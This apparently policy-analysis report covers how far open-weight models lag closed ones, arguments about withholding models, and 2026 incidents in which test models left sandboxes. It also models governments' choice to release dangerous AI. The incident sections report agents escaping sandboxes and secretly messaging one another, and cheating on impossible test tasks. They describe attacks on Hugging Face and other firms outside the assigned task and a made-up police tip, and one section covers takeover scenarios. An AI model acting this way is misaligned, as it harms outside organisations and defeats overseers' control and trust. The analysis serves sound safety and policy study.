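Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The lag averaged four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with. In AISI's own hacking tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as models from four months earlier, and about as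 well on the simulated networks as one released a little under seven months earlier.

| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, models from April and June 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

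The real lag may be longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make the lag nearly eight months. Epoch AI also leaves out closed models that have too few public scores, and companies sometimes don't release their best models. Its figure is therefore closer to the lag behind models the public can use than behind the best model inside a company.

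If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of projection because its comparison covers closed models released up to February, before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in cyber skill. It says the earlier lag does not predict whether open models will match that jump. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber skills doubled every eight months, and cut this to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though nobody yet knew whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

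Later tests suggest that the hardest cyber skills spread more slowly. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Part of the test measured how far a model could get towards a working attack using 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels, and its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

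The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain Kimi K3's weakness. A distilled model can learn only what those answers contain, so rivals have less to copy if a company withholds its model's hacking skills. If so, withholding would lengthen the lag before rivals catch up, as well as make use of it. The tests don't establish this, because Moonshot AI may have fallen behind for other reasons, such as having less computing power.

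The extra months help only if defenders use them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos, which it took as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. Supporters of Project Glasswing hoped for this, but the flaws still have to be fixed. The Firefox attacks suggest that a burst of fixes can also briefly give attackers more flaws to exploit, if they can turn a published fix into an attack before users receive the update. Withholding a strong model therefore improves safety most when companies can also deliver updates quickly.

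### The cost of a longer gap

*Beware delaying public deployment*, the mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that withholding a model from the public treats the wrong stage as dangerous. It describes a simplified takeover in which a company uses an AI system internally to build a more capable successor, then releases the successor, which takes over if it can and wants to. As in the misalignment cycle, the successor's goals are already set during the internal stage, so delaying its release may come too late to change them.

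The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Otherwise the company keeps improving its private models while the public's models stay the same. A delay also puts the public further behind when research is faster. If a company's pace of progress doubled, a four-month delay would put the public behind by what used to be eight months of progress. Other people would have less chance to understand the technology, use it for safety research or balance the power of the company that owned it.

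The writer thinks a company's attempt to withhold a system capable of takeover until it is safe is very unlikely to work. Such a system might appear safe when it wasn't, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it. Competition would press the company to release something so useful, and the system might escape or a thief might publish it. For models close to automating AI research, the writer suggests reversing the usual order by releasing them to the public before using them for internal research. The writer accepts that internal use can help a company check a model's goals, but prefers to start in settings where mistakes would matter less.

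The essay concedes much to the case for withholding models. It accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years, because gradual release also teaches defenders what to expect. In the longer term, it considers delay probably harmful, though not conclusively. It even allows that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public models permanently well behind private ones, so that defenders always had the advantage. That would be expensive and need great discipline, and society might then be unprepared for a sudden jump in what the public could use.

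The writer also concedes that public models help rival developers, who can distil them and use them to automate research. This brings powerful AI closer and reduces the leader's advantage. The writer calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it, and suggests that restrictions like Anthropic's might reduce the harm. The essay differs most from Bostrom on this point, since his main concern is that the leader keeps enough of an advantage to be able to pause.

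The essay's argument also depends on the assumption that delaying a release does not affect a company's internal work. A delay could slow that work by reducing the company's income, or speed it up by freeing computing power that customers would have used. The writer accepts that delaying releases might also be a first step towards delaying internal use, and so could be worthwhile even if it did harm on its own.

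The writer thought Mythos posed a low risk of global catastrophe and tentatively favoured releasing it soon after training. AISI's results weaken the case for early release, because a model can help cyberattackers do serious damage to weakly defended organisations without causing a global catastrophe. The writer also guessed that restricted release misses most of the benefits of public release. That seems right for public awareness and spreading power, but less so for fixing software, because a fairly small number of companies maintain programs that very many people use.

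The balance also differs between biology and cybersecurity. The essay suggests that attackers have a greater natural advantage in biology, but that a company can refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders. Hacking requests are harder to judge, because someone protecting a network may need to know how to break into it. These differences favour a public service with strict limits on biology, and a restricted release for the strongest hacking skills. They give little support to publishing the weights of a model with dangerous skills in either field.

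The table compares the three kinds of access for five routes to catastrophe. "Public" includes open weights, which are the extreme case.

| Route to catastrophe | Most dangerous status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Public, especially with open weights | Far more people can try, and nobody can withdraw published weights. Restricted access reduces the number of people but still depends on vetting them. |
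| Misalignment | Secret | Few people check the model, and it may pass a flaw to its successor before outsiders see either. A restricted release adds some checks. A public release of a model already able to take over could still be disastrous. |
| Seizure of power | Secret | A small group has an ability that nobody else can match or prepare for. Restricted access is little better if all the partners answer to the same leader. |
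| Theft of guarded weights | Secret, by a small margin | The weights are worth most before anyone else has a comparable model, and outsiders cannot press for better security. Thieves can also target restricted and public services. Open weights leave nothing to steal. |
| A rival's surprise (a competitor or hostile state uses an ability others did not expect) | Secret | Nobody outside has had time to build defences. Restricted release warns some defenders, and public release warns nearly everyone but helps other rivals to catch up. |

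## What have unreleased models already done outside the laboratory?

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies, published harmful software and submitted false forms to public agencies while their developers were still testing or training them. Some of the models were never meant for the public, but others were restricted to partners or already on sale. METR had warned in January 2025 that models could do harm before release.

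Most of the serious cases began in hacking tests. A developer usually switches off the filters that customers get to find out how much damage a model could do, then runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. If the sandbox fails, a model with few safeguards has internet access and instructions to break into something.

### A discovery posted to GitHub

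The mildest case, which involved no hacking of another company, concerns an internal general-purpose model at OpenAI that can work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes the model. Outsiders could not use it, but they knew of it because OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a mathematical conjecture.

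OpenAI gave the model a public challenge, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a much better method. OpenAI had told it to report the result only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the challenge's instructions are to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the challenge's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so, whereas earlier models had given up at that point.

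OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite the model's method, and together they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the challenge. OpenAI therefore bore the main loss, because a discovery by its unreleased model had reached its rivals. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and later restored limited access.

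### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents, but suggested it could have been either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

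Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had been taking a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it described as pre-release. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained that the more capable model had driven most of the attack and that the company had never intended to release it. Only a few employees had used it, for research. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but the copies in the test ran with fewer safeguards than customers' copies.

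The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant each to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate. By the end of 13 July they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

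The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and METR found that some of these 198 were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but attacked it anyway.

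The break-in did real but limited damage. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public pages. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that its users download, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. It also reported the break-in to the police.

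According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 May, agents working on an unrelated task used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. A month later, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test but decided they didn't need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

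OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in partly by luck. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It learned that its own agents were responsible only because they had also attacked OpenAI's network, which set off an alert on 19 July. OpenAI then stopped using the research model and locked away the weights.

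METR's inquiry supports the account of what the agents did. Three investigators spent six days at the company. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that nothing else important was removed except where the text says so. The inquiry did not cover the warnings in May or OpenAI's response, so the public has only OpenAI's word for what it knew and how it responded.

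### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three cases came from hacking exercises in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

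In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

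Anthropic found a fourth case in August, in records its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and read personal information, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

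The research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 were unreleased. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may also have been unreleased at the time, since all four cases arose in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release. Their status is uncertain because Opus 4.7 became a public model, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to approved partners in June, and the company has dated the earliest of the three July cases only to April.

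Anthropic has also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the three breaches as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models explained away evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their task.

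The main support for the new view comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

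Anthropic believes that none of the four breaches would have happened if the environment had been properly isolated instead of mistakenly connected to the internet. A mistake does not explain the unauthorised actions in AISI's test of Mythos 5, reported on 4 August, because AISI connected the model on purpose. According to Anthropic, AISI also ran it without its cyber safeguards. Advocates of openness want more independent testing, but it can expose third parties to the same danger as a company's own tests.

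### Visa forms and a false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, less serious than the breaches. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that models had used basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on certain public data. Some of the affected websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations, in some cases because they had asked it not to.

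The State Department, one of two agencies that identified themselves, said Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through its public website. All were incomplete, so the department processed none, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts the 19 in August 2026. The official's dates are better sourced, though second-hand. Neither account identifies the model well enough to tell whether it was public.

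The Philadelphia police disclosed the other case. On 18 July, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a website that asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a made-up report of seeing someone near the scene who matched a description. A spam filter caught the message before detectives read it. Anthropic says the model was producing example text for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that was already on sale, so the incident provides little evidence about the dangers of unreleased models. It does suggest that even a model without exceptional ability can cause trouble when a test connects it to real websites.

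Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had previously done this only for hacking tests and some other high-risk evaluations.

### How late did outsiders learn?

The dates below are from 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Case | Status of the model | Event | Developer found out | Affected party told | Public told |
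|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on GitHub (OpenAI) | Unreleased | Undated | Soon afterwards | The entry was public | 20 July |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Mainly unreleased, partly public | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| First three breaches (Anthropic) | One unreleased; one now restricted and one now public | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
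| Fourth breach (Anthropic) | Unreleased early version | January | August | By September | September |
| One visa application (Anthropic) | Not identified | May | Late September | 8 October | By 10 October |
| Nineteen visa applications (Anthropic) | Not identified | August 2025 or August 2026 | Late September | 8 October | By 10 October |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | Public | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

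Most of these incidents took longer to discover than to disclose. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and nine more to tell the police. It took at least six months to find the January breach. For the three breaches it found in July, it began telling the victims within three days, but by then at least 88 days had passed since the earliest incidents. Better monitoring could have saved months in these cases, while a rule requiring companies to report incidents as soon as they discovered them would have saved days.

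The US government was also not told for 84 days that an agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. The access took place on 18 June, and the government was notified on 10 September.

At OpenAI, the people who saw the first signs did not pass them on to the people who could have acted. The internal team noticed the message board about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the agents were doing. Casar, a US congressman, raised this failure in a follow-up letter to Anthropic and asked what rules Anthropic had for informing its own leadership, the affected parties and the government.

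Victims did not always notice the intrusions themselves. Hugging Face did, with the help of AI monitoring. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, Anthropic had reached two by the time it published, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### Was secrecy to blame?

These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before it is released to the public, but they are weaker evidence that secrecy causes such harm. Nobody at either company decided to release a dangerous system, and in Anthropic's breaches the models reached the internet because of a mistake that could equally have happened in a test of a public model. Two public models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5, also caused trouble.

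The missing safeguards probably mattered more than the models' secrecy. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, would have blocked the three breaches it reported in July. OpenAI says the protections on its commercial products would have identified the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, and customers might still find a way round the filters. But if the companies are right, the same models would have been less likely to cause these incidents in public use than in testing.

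Secrecy did more to delay the response. Hugging Face had to investigate an attack by a model it had never heard of, and no outsider could prepare for the behaviour that OpenAI's staff had seen in May. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic looked for similar cases and found three in two days. The January breach had been in Anthropic's records for half a year, and the company might not have looked for it if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

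The number of known incidents depends on how hard companies look and how much they publish. Anthropic's list is long partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, and even its first, narrower search of hacking tests missed one breach in four. A developer that reports no incidents may have contained its models better or may simply not have searched.

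## What would lead a government to release a system it thinks dangerous?

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic in the incidents of 2026, a government might release a dangerous system on purpose, because it believed that holding back would be worse. It would most likely do so by using the system in operations against a rival. Most published work on this reasoning is about whether a country should race to build AGI, so its conclusions apply only partly to release.

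### The fears behind the decision

The main reason would be fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this argument and rejects it. The argument's supporters believe that AGI can be built soon, and that whoever controls it first could automate most work and research and use the resulting wealth and technology to gain military superiority. Every other country's security would then depend on who controlled it. On this view, delay mainly helps a rival that is already racing.

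American officials and industry figures have made versions of this case. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." All three argue for building AGI first, but none recommends releasing a system believed to be dangerous. An idle system gives its owner little advantage, though, so a government that accepted these arguments could find it hard to leave a finished system unused.

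A government might also fear losing its system before it could use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing a model, and that a state facing domination would have strong reasons to sabotage or even bomb a rival's data centres. They offer this as a reason to doubt that a lead would last, but an official in the leading country could conclude instead that the country should use its system while it still can. Nuclear powers face a similar problem, because a country whose missiles could be found and destroyed would have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously and keep its weapons closer to launch.

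The two sides could agree to hold back, but neither can easily check what the other is doing in its data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore doubt that a moratorium without verification would work. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

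Officials who share the thinking behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of an AI system to avoid falling behind. By comparison, Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept a chance of only about three in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

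### Deterrence by sabotage

Fear of a rival's AI might also restrain the country in the lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect major powers to threaten to sabotage any project that could give one of them control over the rest, and point out that states already have the means, such as cyberattacks. If each side knows that the other can wreck its project, neither gains much by racing ahead. MAIM is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. They present MAIM as a description of how states may come to behave and deny that they are advocating attacks.

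In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reduces the argument to three claims. He writes about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
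| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the US develops ASI | About 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one | Even ASI might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon |
| If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months | About 60% | No American promise would bind the US once it was dominant | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by stealing models |
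| If both happen, the US will back down | About 60% | Americans want to avoid a nuclear war more than they want dominance | The US might think China was bluffing, or move the work underground |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 25%, Delaney's probability for what he calls descriptive MAIM, the conclusion that threats or attacks will stop the US from developing ASI alone. He separates this from normative MAIM, the view that the safest likely path is for the US and China to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage. Someone could accept either conclusion without the other. Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about normative MAIM because they differ on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard alignment is, and how much they would mind a future shared with China.

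He also raises the objection that MAIM has no clear red line. A nuclear launch is a single event, but a country can add chips and lengthen its training runs gradually, so no single step seems worth a war. He answers that ambiguous threats can still deter, and that a country can show where its limits are by escalating in stages. It might begin with cyberattacks and hire criminals to cut cables before it considered assassinations, missile strikes or, at the extreme, nuclear weapons. This would leave time to negotiate, and would also give the leading country time to use its system before losing it.

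MAIM is therefore more convincing as a way to stop a project early than as a way to stop a government from using a finished system. A government could also release a system to carry out the threat, because a strong AI agent might be the best tool for breaking into a rival's data centre.

Secrecy is a further difficulty because a country cannot threaten a project it does not know about. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM might want companies to stop short of the highest of RAND's five security levels, so that rivals could watch their projects and attack them without missiles. That would make the weights easier to steal. People who would rather the US raced ahead might want stronger data centres and a firm promise to retaliate.

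Some critics would rather not rely on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threatened preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the US should prepare to withstand any outcome, including rivals' new military abilities, without aiming to win the race or slow it down. A country that could survive a rival's success would have less reason to release a dangerous system to stop that rival.

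A government acts on its beliefs about AI, whether or not they are true. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to a rival. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answers yes, provided that people believe in powerful AI. Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430* that this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Leaders need to understand AI to prepare for it, but understanding what it might do gives them more reason to fear a rival's project.

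### When a rival is about to deploy

Writers on AI strategy sometimes use the term "rival AI deployment problem" for the question of what a government should do if it has good evidence that another government will soon be able to deploy advanced AI. It could accept the outcome, negotiate terms beforehand or try to coerce its rival.

A government that accepts that a rival will build the system avoids a conflict but leaves the rival to decide how carefully to proceed and what to use the system for. States have sometimes accepted this even when the stakes were very high. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union but did not attack to preserve its monopoly, although the mathematician John von Neumann favoured an attack.

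Negotiators would have to agree on limits to what each side did with its system, as well as on safety tests, because a system that obeyed its operators perfectly could still threaten their enemies. Coercion through sanctions, covert sabotage or the threat of force requires no agreement, but it may only delay a determined rival, and it can escalate into a war that neither side intended.

A government with a comparable system could also use it first. The people deciding might think this sensible whether or not the law would treat it as self-defence.

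### Release or wait?

A careful government might release a system it thinks dangerous if it considers waiting worse. Suppose it believes that release would cause a disaster with probability *p*, and that if it waits, a rival will win with probability *q*. Suppose also that it considers the rival's victory half as bad as the disaster, and that release would rule out that victory. If *D* is the harm from the disaster, the expected harm is *p* × *D* from release and *q* × *D*/2 from waiting, so release looks better whenever *p* is less than half of *q*.

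The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Chance that the rival wins if the government waits (*q*) | Cost of the rival's victory | Release looks better if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Half of *D* | 20% |
| 10% | Half of *D* | 5% |
| 40% | All of *D* ("Better dead than Red") | 40% |
| 40% | One tenth of *D* | 4% |
| 40%, and the rival's system is equally dangerous | Half of *D*, if no disaster occurs | 25% |

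In the last row, the disaster can happen even if the government waits. If the rival gets there first, its system causes the same disaster with probability *p*, and otherwise the rival wins. The expected loss from waiting is *q* × [*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *D*/2]. With *q* at 40%, this equals the expected loss from release when *p* is 25%. The government tolerates more danger from its own system because it might face the same danger from the rival's.

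Each side's preparations can also push the other towards release. Suppose that *p* is 10% for both countries, so each prefers to release once *q* rises above 20%. Both start with *q* at 10%, so they wait. Then one connects its system to a military network as a precaution. The other finds out, raises its estimate of *q* to 30% and starts preparing too, which leads the first to raise its own estimate above 20%. Both now prefer to release, although neither system has become any safer and neither country wanted to go first. Even imperfect inspections could reverse this if they brought both estimates back below 20%, but an inspection that found the rival ready to act would make matters worse.

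Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse a similar choice from both sides at once. In their model, two countries each decide whether to develop AGI carefully or accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which represents the catastrophic risk. A careful country facing an accelerating rival has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

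(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and *x* is one in four. The left side is then 2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate and receive 5 each on average, although they would have received 6 each if both had stayed careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If the shared cost is 3, neither country gains by accelerating while the other is careful. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do so, because it bears the shared cost either way and staying careful would make it more likely to come second.

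Greater danger therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries would need ways to verify each other's commitments. When they extend the model over many rounds, cooperation is easiest while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful work brings greater benefits in the meantime. That is a reason to negotiate before either side has a system ready to use.

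In the model, the countries are identical and equally well informed, and two accelerating countries create no more risk than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if these assumptions changed, or if the country that comes second gained an advantage by learning from the first.

### Would release achieve its purpose?

A government that cannot control its system may gain nothing by releasing it. Delaney notes that a misaligned superintelligence could take power from both the US and China. An official who fears foreign domination has little to gain from that outcome. RAND (2026) argues more broadly that, in national competition, AI's value to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and wider disruption.

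This objection is strong if a system is certain to escape control, but officials would seldom be certain. They might believe that the system would probably obey, or they might want only to damage a rival, which takes less control than running an economy or an army. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, which showed that a system can pursue its assigned task and still attack the wrong target. An agent sent to disable one data centre might do so but also damage systems its operators meant to leave alone.

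A government might also accept the risk in stages, giving the system slightly more freedom each time the government seemed to be falling behind. If each of five such steps carried a 5% chance of disaster, the total chance would be about 23%, even if nobody would have approved that much risk at the start.

The advantage also might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need to be far ahead, with AI at level 30 on an imagined scale while its rivals were at level 15. A one-level lead might achieve little. Rivals could steal or distil the stronger model, and military strength may still depend on mass-producing weapons such as drones, a process robots cannot yet speed up very much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one.

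The highest acceptable risk of disaster depends heavily on how much release would reduce the rival's chance of winning. If release cut that chance from 40% to 30% instead of to zero, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 20% to about 6%. The case for release is weaker still for someone who doubts that AI gives anyone a lasting advantage, because they have less reason to fear a rival winning.

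### Who decides how much risk to accept?

Raising *q* from 10% to 40% makes a system with a 15% chance of causing a disaster look worth releasing, even though the system has not changed. An official can therefore weaken the safety standard just by describing the adversary as more advanced. The calculation has no safeguard against a wrong description, and evidence about a secret foreign project may be poor.

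Something similar is already happening, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They accuse AI companies and some safety organisations of using talk of an arms race with China to justify putting poorly tested AI into military and other critical systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example from civilian policy, in which OpenAI argued against certain rules, including some on copyrighted material, by warning that they would hurt the US in its race with China.

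Khlaaf and Myers West reject the idea that rivalry forces a country to lower its standards. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, supported the use of the bomb against Japan and later helped found the formal study of risk. During the nuclear arms race he still proposed strict limits for nuclear power, including a maximum of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept. He associated leaving that decision to experts with autocracy.

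The illustrative thresholds look very high compared with the standards of ordinary safety engineering. Engineers grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed. The least demanding of the four grades allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the most demanding in no more than 0.01%. The comparison is rough, because these figures measure the reliability of a safeguard, not the chance of a national catastrophe. Even so, a government that accepted a 20% risk of disaster would be tolerating twice the maximum failure rate of the least demanding grade, for a far worse kind of failure.

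A government that weakens its standards to rush a model into use may also make itself easier to attack. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that commercial models give an adversary new ways to get into military systems, for example by tampering with the data or software behind the models.

They would dispute much of the release-or-wait calculation. They regard claims about catastrophic AI as speculative, consider the comparison with nuclear weapons mostly unfounded, and focus on present military uses such as choosing targets. Their objection to letting developers set the threshold holds even for someone who takes superintelligence seriously. It is a weaker reply to an official who has good evidence that a rival is about to act, because a strict domestic standard cannot control a foreign system.

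### Does restraint by one side help?

That official would reply that holding back alone may only change who releases a dangerous system. People everywhere would still face the danger, perhaps from a less careful government's system, and the cautious country would also have lost.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take seriously the argument that a country should race if its rival will. They first describe the race as its supporters see it. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, to reflect the risk of catastrophe. A country whose rival races still does better by racing, which gets it 1, than by holding back, which gets it 0. They say that the exact numbers matter little, and remain unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its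 rival will. They argue against racing because the rival's choice is uncertain and can be influenced. In 2025 they did not think that the US and China were yet racing to AGI, and they argued that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to do the same.

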